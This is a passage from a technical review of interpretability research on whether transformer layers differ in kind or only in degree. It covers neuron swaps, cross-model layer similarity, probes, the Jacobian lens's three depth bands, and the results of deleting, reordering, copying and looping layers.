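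Oh and colleagues also tested whether the model needs each output vector to stay with its own input vector, by swapping output vectors among neurons partway through training and then continuing training. The input vectors barely changed direction, while each output vector turned towards the one originally paired with its new input vector. In three of the four runs, the loss recovered fully even though the output vectors reached a cosine of only about 0.5 with those original vectors. A layer can therefore work equally well with a different arrangement of input and output vectors, so a difference in these cosines between two layers need not mean that the layers contribute differently to the prediction.

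## Whole layers compared by similarity, probes and readouts

Comparing neurons can exaggerate the differences between layers, so researchers also compare what whole layers represent. One way is to check which texts have similar activations at each layer. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) does this for 24 open-weight language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

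They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the activation vector at the last token after every layer. For each text, they then found the ten other texts whose vectors at that layer had the highest cosine similarity with its own. The similarity of layers l and m is the average share of these ten neighbours that the two layers have in common:

S(l, m) = average over texts x of |N_l(x) ∩ N_m(x)| / 10

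N_l(x) is the set of the ten nearest neighbours of text x at layer l. The two layers can belong to different models, even if their vectors have different lengths, because the measure compares only lists of texts. By chance, two lists would share 10/2,047 of their entries, or about 0.5%.

One of the texts is about training for ice climbing. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours are the same in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. Six are the same in layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model. But layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model have none in common. Many of the texts that the two earlier layers place close together end with a request to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature to explain which texts the later layers place close together.

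In every pair of models, as in this example, layers at about the same proportion of the total depth are more similar than other pairs of layers. Neighbouring layers resemble each other anyway, so the researchers used a null baseline that preserves this local resemblance. They cut each table of similarities into blocks of five by five layers and reassembled the blocks at random 100,000 times. Corresponding depths matched more strongly in the real tables than in the scrambled ones, with p ≤ 0.005 for every pair of models.

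Activations therefore change systematically with depth, and these changes follow a similar sequence in independently trained models, so the differences between layers are not accidents of one training run. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found when they matched neurons between copies of GPT-2.

### Why change with depth fits both views

A text's nearest neighbours can change completely between layers even if no feature appears or disappears. Suppose every layer represents a text's topic and its ending. Text A is a sports report that ends with a request to follow its author, text B is a political report with the same ending, and text C is a sports report with a different ending. The distance from A to B then equals the strength of the topic feature, and the distance from A to C equals the strength of the ending feature. In an early layer with strengths of 0.2 for topic and 1.0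 for ending, A's nearest neighbour is B. In a later layer with the strengths reversed, it is C. These layers differ only in degree, but C would also be the nearest neighbour if the later layer had no ending feature at all, so comparing nearest neighbours can't distinguish the two cases.

A block pattern with sharp borders would be more informative. Suppose that in a six-layer model, layers 1 to 3 have similarities of 0.8 with one another, and so do layers 4 to 6, but layers 3 and 4 have a similarity of only 0.2. Layer 3 would be more like layer 1 than like layer 4, although layer 4 is closer. Steady change could not produce this pattern, so something must change quickly between layers 3 and 4. The pattern would not show whether features disappear there or only lose strength.

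Wolfram and Schein did not test for such borders. Their test compares layers at corresponding depths with all other pairs of layers, so a model that changes gradually and a model with separate blocks would both pass. They did notice uneven change when they compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B. The early layers corresponded almost one to one, many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few of the smaller one, and the late layers were all fairly similar. They suggest that models of any size need roughly the same number of layers to parse their input and use the remaining layers for the more abstract work in the middle.

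The pattern also depends on the text, so two layers can look alike on one set of inputs and different on another. On random strings of characters, early and late layers of different models resembled one another, while the middle layers did not. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings that ended in the same few characters. In another test, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at all depths on web text, but their late layers differed on prompts that contained instructions.

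### What a probe can show

Similarity scores don't reveal what a layer represents. To find out, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a layer's activations. A linear probe computes

score = w · a_l(x) + b

and answers yes if the score is positive. The researcher fits w and b separately for each layer and tests the probe on examples that were not in its training data. High accuracy means that the information is available at that layer in a form that a linear function can extract.

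High probe accuracy at a layer does not mean that any later layer uses the information, or that this layer computed it, since an earlier layer may have written it. Falling accuracy is just as hard to interpret, because accuracy can fall while the feature stays equally strong. Suppose a feature moves the activation to +1 or −1 along the probe's direction, and other features add random variation along it. The probe is right 98% of the time if that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 2.

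Tenney and colleagues argued in 2019 that BERT, an early transformer, handles language in the traditional order, with grammar in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. Niu and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found that it did not conclusively support such a clean separation.

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested the idea of a hierarchy on newer models, beginning with the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B. He used short texts and three levels of abstraction:

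- Single items: whether an object such as an apple has a certain property, such as being edible. He tested 20 properties and 300 objects.
- Relations between two items: for example, whether a church and an organ are related, or whether a deer would eat a leaf.
- Analogies between four items: whether "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid. In the hard version, the invalid texts only exchange the last two words, so each half still contains a sensible pair.

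Information about single items was easiest to extract from layers 2 to 7, about relations from layers 8 to 12, and about analogies from layers 10 to 15. This order fits a hierarchy from simple to abstract, although the last two ranges overlap. The result doesn't require the layers to differ in kind, because each type of information becomes easier and then harder to extract over several layers.

The test on deer and leaves was stricter than the others because Bogdan trained the probe only on plant-eating animals and tested it on meat-eaters, or the reverse. A probe that had learned to recognise particular foods or animals would fail, so success suggests that the activations represent the relation itself. Accuracy peaked at layer 10, close to the peaks for the other relations.

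Bogdan also put about 100 words of filler after each short text and probed the activations at the last word of the filler. Accuracy stayed well above chance, but the peaks moved to deeper layers. The filler put the information further back in the text without making it more abstract. A late peak can therefore mean that a layer has gathered information from a distance rather than that the information is highly abstract.

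### Two peaks in a larger model

In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the probes for relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12 to 16 and at layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between them. If abstraction rose steadily with depth, each property should have a single peak, so this model does not follow a single gradient. The peaks were clearest in the vectors that attention and the MLP add to the residual stream, so they are not just a result of the stream carrying old information forward.

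The second peak, at 31% to 41% of the total depth, roughly matches the smaller model's peak for relations, at 29% to 43%. The early peak, at 15% to 20%, has no counterpart in the smaller model. Between the two peaks, information from texts before the filler became easier to extract from the attention outputs, so these layers may be collecting information from earlier in the text. Bogdan offers two other interpretations, that the level of abstraction falls and rises again or that the model contains several hierarchies in parallel.

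He also found that adjacent layers of the larger model seemed to alternate in what their attention outputs represented, which did not happen in the smaller one. Together with the two peaks, this suggests that neighboring layers can perform different operations while distant layers perform similar ones. But a dip in accuracy is only a difference in degree unless accuracy falls to chance. The comparison also involves just two models, and the larger one, Llama 3.3, differs in training as well as size because Meta released it only in an instruction-tuned version. Bogdan's results are good evidence against one smooth gradient in the larger model, but they can't show that size causes the second peak.

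### Several levels of abstraction in one layer

A single curve over depth also assumes that everything in a layer is about equally abstract. Robinson, Conwell and Bonner (2024), in *Representational subspaces with different levels of abstraction in transformers*, question this assumption, using the weights of LayerNorm. After LayerNorm has standardised the stream's vector, it multiplies each coordinate j by a learned weight w_j and adds a constant:

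LayerNorm(x)_j = w_j (x_j − mean) / (standard deviation) + c_j

If w_j is close to zero, almost nothing from coordinate j reaches the attention or MLP that follows. Robinson and colleagues found that w_j was close to zero for about 45% of the coordinates in early layers of a vision transformer, ViT-CLIP, and about 97% in early layers of the language model Llama-2.

The researchers divided ViT-CLIP's coordinates into three groups. One mostly encodes each patch's position in the image. Another mostly reflects the image's content and resembles the input less and less with depth, as a standard hierarchy predicts. The third consists of the coordinates with near-zero weights, and its resemblance to the input drops sharply after the first layer. They then compared each group with brain scans of one person looking at photographs. The position group was most similar to early visual areas of the brain,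 while the near-zero group was slightly more similar than the content group to a later area that responds to objects and scenes.

If this is right, two layers could be almost the same in one group of coordinates and very different in another, and a similarity score for the whole layer would blend the two. But the three groups come from one vision model. For language models, the abstract reports only the near-zero weights, which are weak evidence by themselves because a matrix multiplies LayerNorm's output. A LayerNorm weight of 0.01 followed by a matrix weight of 100 has the same effect as two weights of 1. The figures also set the cutoff for near-zero weights at 5% of the largest weight in the layer. If the 97% relies on that cutoff, a few very large weights could make ordinary ones look negligible.

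### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) make the strongest recent claim that layers form distinct bands. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation at any layer into a ranked list of words. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, and it starts from what an activation causes the model to say.

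A small change to the stream at layer l and position t changes the final stream at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final stream per unit of change in coordinate j at layer l. The researchers average the matrix over 1,000 prompts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onward:

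J_l = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(l, t)

Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another, while a second direction raises it by 1 in both. The first direction's effects cancel, and only the second counts as a general tendency to say "Paris". To read an activation h, the researchers apply the averaged matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

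readout(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h))

Here norm is the final normalisation, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout lists the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. Each token's lens vector at each layer l is the token's row of W_U J_l.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to a middle layer, as if J_l left every vector unchanged. This works poorly in earlier layers because features change direction as they pass through the model. The averaged Jacobian corrects for this.

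In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". In the middle of that word, the readout first showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at deeper layers, then "seven". In the last few layers it changed to "edly", the next part of the word. None of the arithmetic appeared in the model's output.

### Three bands of layers

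Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues number the model's depth from 0 to 100 and report results for 25 evenly spaced layers. They divide the layers into an early band (0 to about 38), a middle band (about 38 to 92) and a final band (about 92 to 100). They call the middle band a "workspace", after a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes. The table summarises how the bands differ.

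| Measure | Early band | Middle band | Final band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical readout | Noisy and mostly meaningless | Concepts related to the text or task | The next token |
| Agreement with the model's next token | Near zero for most of the band | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the readout scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Same top word at nearby positions | About as often as chance | Much more often than chance | Falls towards chance |
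| Share of the stream's dimensions that the lens vectors occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

High kurtosis is a sign that the readout is not random. The baseline for the fourth row is the same readouts with their positions shuffled.

The researchers also estimated how many lens vectors are in use at once. They approximated each activation as a sum of a few lens vectors, adding vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The count is near zero in the first third of the layers and levels off at about 25 in the middle band. This pattern looks more like a difference in kind than any of the crosscoder curves do.

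Even so, the middle band is not uniform. In one experiment, a sentence implied a country without naming it, and the researchers removed the lens vector for that country at different depths. Removing it between depths 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say the country's name, whatever the task. When they removed it between depths 38 and 54, the model could still name the country, but it became about five times as likely to say that name when asked for a different country. Removing another country's vector at the same depth had a much smaller effect. The model therefore seems to use the same concept first to keep track of what the sentence implies and later to choose a word.

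### How sharp are the borders?

The main evidence for sharp borders comes from comparing the lens vectors of different layers. For each layer, the researchers computed a table K_l of the similarities between the lens vectors of all pairs of tokens. They then compared these tables with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(l, m) = ⟨K_l, K_m⟩ / (‖K_l‖ ‖K_m‖)

The numerator sums the products of matching entries after centring, and the result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. The comparison shows three blocks, with high similarity within each and lower similarity between them, a pattern that would rule out steady change.

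However, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues caution that sampling only some of the layers makes the borders look sharper than they are. In a model with 100 layers, for example, 25 evenly spaced layers would be four apart, so a change spread over four layers would appear as a single step. They add that some models have more gradual transitions and can also have smaller blocks inside the larger ones.

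A border between blocks of lens vectors also doesn't necessarily mean that the layers inside each block are alike. The lens vectors at a layer depend on every layer after it, so if one layer changed the stream in an unusual way, all the lens vectors before it would include that change and those after it would not. A single unusual layer could therefore create a border between two groups of otherwise similar layers.

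Other measurements make the first border look more gradual. The Jacobian lens vectors are almost at right angles to those of the logit lens at the beginning of the middle band, and their cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 over the next 20 points of depth. The border's position also depends on the method, and a researcher with only the logit lens would place it about 20 points deeper. On a question that requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens shows "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the logit lens produces meaningless fragments before depth 58. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, shows "red" from depth 38 onward and mostly misses the intermediate step.

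The second border is no clearer than the first. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear in the middle band too, though less reliably than at the end. The researchers admit that they located this border after looking at the data and have no principled definition of what separates the two bands.

### Does the early band lack concepts?

All the measures in the table use the lens, so the early band could be a failure of the lens rather than a property of the model. The averaged Jacobian is a linear approximation, and it is probably least accurate in the early layers because the most layers follow them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know whether early layers lack such concepts or represent them in a form the lens can't read.

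Bogdan's probes suggest that the early layers carry at least some meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, whether an object is edible was easiest to extract in layers 2 to 7, or about 7% to 25% of the way through the model. Readouts from the Claude models are mostly noise at those depths. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a probe and a lens can also disagree within one model. When Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence in the past tense, a probe for tense responded strongly, but the word "past" ranked low in the readout. The model had information about the tense, but not in a form ready to be output as a word, so an empty readout is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

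The lens also covers only a small part of each layer. Even in the middle band, lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. The researchers also fitted sparse autoencoders and found that, excluding features that only promote the next token, at most about 15% of features align closely with a few lens vectors. Many of the remaining features concern details of syntax or format, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. The three bands could be real for concepts that the model is ready to express, while the other features change gradually with depth or follow a different pattern.

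The lens can output only single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot", and an idea without a short name may not appear at all. The researchers built another lens for longer words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to each word. It recovered multi-token concepts much better, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does. They describe the Jacobian lens as approximate and incomplete, and note that some readouts are uninterpretable even in the middle band.

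Most of their results come from large, fully trained Claude models. They don't know whether smaller models have the same bands or when in training the bands appear.

### Ambiguity becomes all-or-none

One experiment tests the first border without the lens. The researchers took the embeddings of two country names, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, and mixed them:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

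At α = 0 the input is country B, at α = 1 it is country A, and at 0.5 it is halfway between them. They put this mixture in place of the country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At every layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

share = (h_α − h_0) · (h_1 − h_0) / ‖h_1 − h_0‖²

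In the early layers, the share rises roughly in proportion to α, so the activation reflects the ambiguity of the input. From a depth of about 38, the share is close to 0 or 1 for most values of α and switches abruptly between the two.

An average could hide whether individual activations are intermediate, so the researchers looked at the full distribution for the most ambiguous mixtures. In the early layers, the shares cluster around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the part of the activation that the lens can read has two clear peaks, near 0 and near 1, with little between them. The rest of the activation still has many values near 0.5 at that depth, but it too splits into two peaks by the middle of the band. Most studies of layers and neurons don't show a gap like this.

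But the gap is between responses to an input, and the change from layer to layer is gradual. The researchers measured the width of the transition, which is how much α must change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. A response proportional to the input would have a width of 0.8. The width falls steeply between depths of about 21 and 42, so most of the sharpening happens before the border at 38.

An all-or-none response can develop even in a stack of identical layers. Suppose each layer turns a share s into 3s² − 2s³, which pushes values above 0.5 slightly up and values below 0.5 slightly down. Over five layers, a share of 0.60 becomes 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, while a share of 0.40 falls to 0.03. By then, nearly every input has gone to one side or the other. The experiment is good evidence that middle layers resolve ambiguity that early layers preserve, but its result doesn't require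 a special layer or band that makes the decision. Ordinary text also wouldn't produce the mixed embeddings it used.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss this result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the study. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, and that theory predicts that information enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-none way. In their first draft, they wrote that the study had not established this, and proposed showing the model a stimulus at increasing strengths, or exactly at the threshold, to look for two distinct outcomes. They later added a note that the ambiguity experiment shows a quick transition to an all-or-none representation, but they still write in the published commentary that this property "remains to be fully demonstrated".

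### Directions in ordinary neurons

Dehaene and Naccache also point out an important difference from the brain. Their theory predicts a dedicated population of workspace neurons, with long connections and a particular distribution over the cortex. In Claude, the representations that the lens identifies are directions spread over ordinary units that also carry other information. The study's claim is therefore about features and depth, and it provides no evidence of a separate type of neuron.

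The weights of individual neurons support this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared each MLP neuron's weights with equal numbers of lens vectors and weight vectors of neurons in adjacent layers, and checked which kind contained the closest match. If neither kind tended to match better, half of the neurons would be closest to a lens vector. The actual share is about 15% in layers before the middle band and 60% to 65% within it. Neurons that match each kind of vector occur in both sets of layers, so the layers differ greatly in proportions but don't divide into two types.

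A similar comparison uses sparse autoencoder features instead of lens vectors and treats neurons' input and output weights separately. Features that align closely with the lens match input weights most often near the start of the middle band, and output weights most often near its end. The middle band therefore seems to shift from using these concepts to writing them into the stream in preparation for the output, which is another sign of change within a band.

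Some attention heads are better candidates for a specialised group. The researchers looked for heads that copy lens vectors strongly from one position to another without confusing them with each other, and selected the best 1% of heads in the middle band. The 1% cutoff was their choice, but the best 1% of heads for several other sets of directions, including the same lens vectors after a random rotation, scored clearly lower on both criteria. Switching off the selected heads removed up to 33% of the top 25 words from the readouts at the most affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads from the same layers. It changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads therefore matter much more for moving concepts between positions than for predicting most tokens, though the published scores don't show whether a gap separates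 them from the next best heads.

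## Removing, swapping, repeating and sharing layers

Researchers test whether one layer could do another's work by changing the network itself, because similar activations don't show this. If two neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing, swapping them should barely affect performance. If a layer has a job of its own, deleting it should impair a specific ability. And if the differences between layers are small, a model should do almost as well when several layers share one set of weights.

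### What a harmless swap means

Let f and g stand for what two neighbouring layers add to the stream x. In the normal order, the result is x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). In the opposite order, it is x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)). If both additions are small, the two results differ by about

G f(x) − F g(x)

where F and G are the Jacobians of f and g.

Swapping two layers has no effect if they are identical or if neither reads what the other writes. For example, a layer that marks French text and a layer that marks digits could be swapped without effect, although they have nothing in common. A harmless swap therefore shows that the order of the two layers hardly matters, not that they do the same work. A harmful swap is more informative because it shows that the layers differ.

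### The middle layers tolerate deletion and swapping

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that the altered models' most likely next token matched the original models' 72% to 95% of the time. That range can't include the first layer, where either change was catastrophic in every model. Without a working first layer, the models spread their predictions over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was about as harmful in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

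*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any single layer except the first barely raises perplexity. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found the same pattern, including the first-layer exception, in ResNets, which are image-recognition networks with a residual stream. Similar networks without residual connections performed badly after a deletion, so some of the tolerance comes from the architecture.

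Lad and colleagues consider the first layer an extension of the embedding. It converts each token's starting vector into the form that all later layers use, so the rest of the network doesn't work without it. This makes the first layer the clearest example of a layer with a distinct function.

In the middle of the network, swapping two adjacent layers did less damage than deleting one. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, while deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5, so the only difference is whether layer 3 runs late or not at all. Layer 3 evidently still contributes something useful when it runs late. That would happen whether layers 3 and 4 did the same work or unrelated work.

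### Why a harmless deletion can mislead

Later layers can compensate for a missing one. Suppose layer 20 adds 2 to the score for "Paris", and layer 21 adds 1 only when that score is still low. Deleting layer 20 then lowers the score by only 1, because layer 21 makes up the rest. Lad and colleagues cite earlier research on this "self-repair". Normalisation can have a similar effect without any layer changing its output. If a deletion shortens the stream, rescaling gives more weight to everything that remains, which is the reverse of how entropy neurons work.

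An average can also hide the complete failure of a rare skill. Suppose a layer only helps the model close brackets in code, which matters for one token in 1,000. If deleting the layer raises the loss on those tokens from 0.1 to 3.1, the average loss rises by 0.003, and at most 0.1% of the top predictions change. A model that keeps 95% of its top predictions could have lost many such skills. Lad and colleagues found a similar pattern of damage on three standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks test common skills.

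### Four proposed stages

The uneven damage led Lad and colleagues to propose that inference has four stages. They looked for signs of each in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

| Stage | Proposed work | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Deletions and swaps do severe damage; attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
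| Feature engineering | Builds features of meaning from the context | Probes for meaning improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the predicted distribution narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that only add noise to the prediction | Suppression neurons take over, MLP outputs grow, and the distribution narrows further |

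In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, one attention head connects the last token of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to the word's first token, but doesn't do this for ordinary sequences of tokens. A probe that judges whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences works best in the middle layers. Groups of prediction neurons are more informative than any one of them for predicting whether the next token will end in "-ing", which is why the third stage is called an ensemble.

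To test the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row. In the second half of the network, this made the predictions more confident. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. A second pass through these layers seems to add more of the same useful effect.

Most of the signs change gradually. Prediction neurons follow much the same course as in Gurnee and colleagues' models, peaking at about 85% of the depth. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer can take part in several stages. Their sharpest evidence is a block pattern in the similarity of layer outputs, found in models including GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. The strength of the stages also varies between model families. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons,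 at least three times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia. The stages therefore describe a common order of work better than they describe four types of layer.

### Reordering and copying the middle layers

Changing one layer at a time leaves the rest of the network free to compensate. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed many middle layers at once. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24, and kept the outermost layers in place. The following changes are in order from least to most harmful, judged by the typical benchmark score:

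1. Give all the middle layers the same input, average their outputs, and repeat this three times.
2. Run the middle layers in random order.
3. Run them in reverse order.
4. Give them all the same input and average their outputs, but only once.
5. Skip them.
6. Replace each of them with a copy of the centre layer.

Performance declined gradually under most of these changes. Even in reverse order, the layers were more useful than no layers. But replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer soon reduced performance to chance, so the middle layers do not all do the same thing. The same layers could be reordered with less damage, which shows that tolerance of reordering is weak evidence that layers do the same thing.

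Copying a layer can do extra damage if the copies add similar vectors to the stream, whatever each layer's job is. The sum of 16 vectors of length 1 has a length of about 4 if their directions are unrelated, but nearly 16 if the vectors are almost the same. *Loop-μP* (2026) reports a contrast of this kind in untrained transformers, where repeated passes through one stack of layers add positively correlated vectors and separate stacks add almost unrelated ones. Copies could therefore push the stream far outside the range that the last layers can handle. The same would happen if the middle layers all performed one type of operation on different features, so the failure doesn't show that their operations differ in kind.

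Sun and colleagues tried repeating the parallel layers because some layers might act only after others have prepared their input. They compare such a layer to a painter who adds wheels only once the canvas shows a car. Repetition might also help for a simpler reason: averaging the outputs of M layers reduces each layer's contribution to 1/M of its normal strength, and running them M times would roughly restore the total. Both explanations fit the finding that the best number of repetitions grows in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

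When the middle layers ran in parallel, Llama 2 declined gently on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Sun and colleagues summarised five benchmarks by their median, which hides the larger loss on GSM8K. If four benchmarks kept 80% of their score and the fifth fell to zero, the median would still be 80%. They conclude that mathematical reasoning depends more on the order of the layers than tasks such as commonsense completion do.

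### Two halves of a deep model

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, focused on maths because, they note, Gromov and colleagues had found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on the knowledge test MMLU but a larger effect on maths. Most of their own experiments use the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K.

They skipped one layer s and measured how much this changed what each later layer l adds to the stream:

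change = ‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖

Here c_l is the layer's normal contribution, and c′_l is its contribution when the model skips layer s. The researchers took the largest change over all tokens and problems instead of the average, because the model might need some layers only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less but affected the final prediction about as much. The later layers therefore seem to make important contributions that are largely independent of one another. The small changes also limit how much these layers can compensate for a missing one, because a layer can compensate only by changing what it adds.

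In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, since a layer can influence later tokens only through the attention of layers above it. But a layer just past the middle still has almost 40 layers above it, so the architecture doesn't force the drop there.

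Other measures change at about the same depth. The layers' contributions become much smaller relative to the stream, and the logit lens's output begins to approach the final prediction. The cosine between a layer's contribution and the stream changes from mostly negative to positive. (This is not the cosine that separates enrichment from depletion neurons.) Several measures changing together are better evidence for a boundary between two groups of layers than a single curve would be. The first half collects and combines information that other tokens can use, and the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

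### What deeper models do with their extra layers

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models make more use of their later layers on harder problems. The average depth of the layers that influence later predictions was about the same for easy and hard maths problems, and for questions that require more or fewer steps of reasoning. If a model solved problems step by step through its layers, it should use the later ones more when a problem is harder.

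They also compared two independently trained Qwen models of different depths. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the deeper model's stream from the shallower model's. The best predictions came from layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, each taking a smaller step. On this view, adding layers creates differences in degree.

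Wolfram and Schein's comparison of 24 models supports the match in relative depth. But the position of the best match doesn't show how close that match is. A deeper model could add new features at every depth and still correspond best to the shallower model at the same relative depth. Only the size of the remaining error could reveal them. Using probes, Bogdan also found an early peak in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no counterpart in a smaller one. The extra layers do seem useful, because Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicts benchmark performance among 132 open models even after controlling for other measures of scale.

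### Studies that find larger differences between layers

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that how easily layers can replace one another depends on the model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and Gemma 2B to judge whether statements follow from a set of facts and rules. The middle layers were hard to replace in GPT-2 and Gemma, while layers in DeepSeek became more interchangeable with depth. Layers were also less replaceable for rules of the form "if A, then B" than for rules about all members of a group.

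Their "layer swap" replaces the output of one layer with the output of another and runs the rest of the model as usual, without changing the order of the layers. Since a layer receives only the stream, giving layer 7 the output of layer 3 is the same as skipping layers 4 to 6. Giving it the output of layer 9 makes the model run layers 7 to 9 a second time. The test is therefore harsher than exchanging two neighbours, which helps to explain why GPT-2's middle layers look fragile here but robust in Lad and colleagues' experiments. The three models also differ in size and design, and the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only small additions to the other two models, so the differences between them may not come from how each model originally organised its layers.

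*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) reports the most extreme contrasts between layers. It studies one small model, the 30-layer SmolLM2-135M, and measures perplexity on ten sentences. Replacing a layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights raised perplexity by 63,419% for layer 11 but lowered it by 0.6% for layer 17.

This is not the same as deleting a layer. The order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary, so averaging two layers' weights combines unrelated neurons, and the result need not resemble either layer. The classification of layers as "redundant" is also doubtful:

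- The first and last layers have a listed cost of 0.0%, but each has only one neighbour, so the method doesn't apply to them. Adding noise to the last layer's weights raised perplexity from 22.6 to 1,289.
- Setting two supposedly redundant layers to zero raised perplexity to almost a million.

Layer 11 stands out in more than one test. Noise in its weights raised perplexity to 4,323, and after 200 steps of retraining that layer alone, perplexity was still 176. It is a good candidate for an irreplaceable layer. But results from one model with 135 million parameters aren't enough to establish that such layers are common. None of the eight models that Lad and colleagues tested had a middle layer like it, and seven of those models were larger.

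### Training one layer to work at several depths

All the tests so far alter a finished model, in which each layer was trained at only one position. A looped transformer avoids this problem because it runs the same layers several times from the start of training. If each depth needed its own kind of layer, extra passes through the same weights should help little.

Repeated passes through the same layers bring a clear benefit when the number of parameters stays fixed. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained models with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 32 passes. Looping improved predictions in every design they tried up to about 16 passes, but the gains shrank as passes were added and eventually reversed. In *LoopFormer* (2026), looping three shared layers a few times worked about as well as an ordinary three-layer model, and looping them more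 times worked much better. *Parcae* (2026) describes a looped model that matches the benchmark performance of ordinary models up to twice its size.

A layer can therefore learn to do useful work at several depths. This is consistent with the failure of Sun and colleagues' copied layers, which had learned to work at only one depth. A model doesn't need completely different layers, but the layers of ordinary models may still differ.

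### What sharing costs at equal compute

At a fixed number of parameters, a looped model has the advantage of more computation. The stricter comparison is with an ordinary model that performs the same number of layer computations using separate weights. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made this comparison in 116 training runs. All their models ran 20 layers per token. The first two and last two were always separate, and the 16 in between were either 16 separate layers, eight layers run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. The researchers fitted the loss L with

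L = E + A (N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of passes, and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating the block helps. If φ is 1, repeating the block helps as much as adding new layers, and if φ is 0, it doesn't help at all.

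The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. For r = 4 passes, r^φ is about 1.9, so four passes through four layers are equivalent to about 7.6 separate layers, slightly less than half of the 16 they replace. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. In a test with about 20 times as much compute as the largest fitted runs, the looped model's loss was still 0.061 higher, which corresponds to about 6% higher perplexity.

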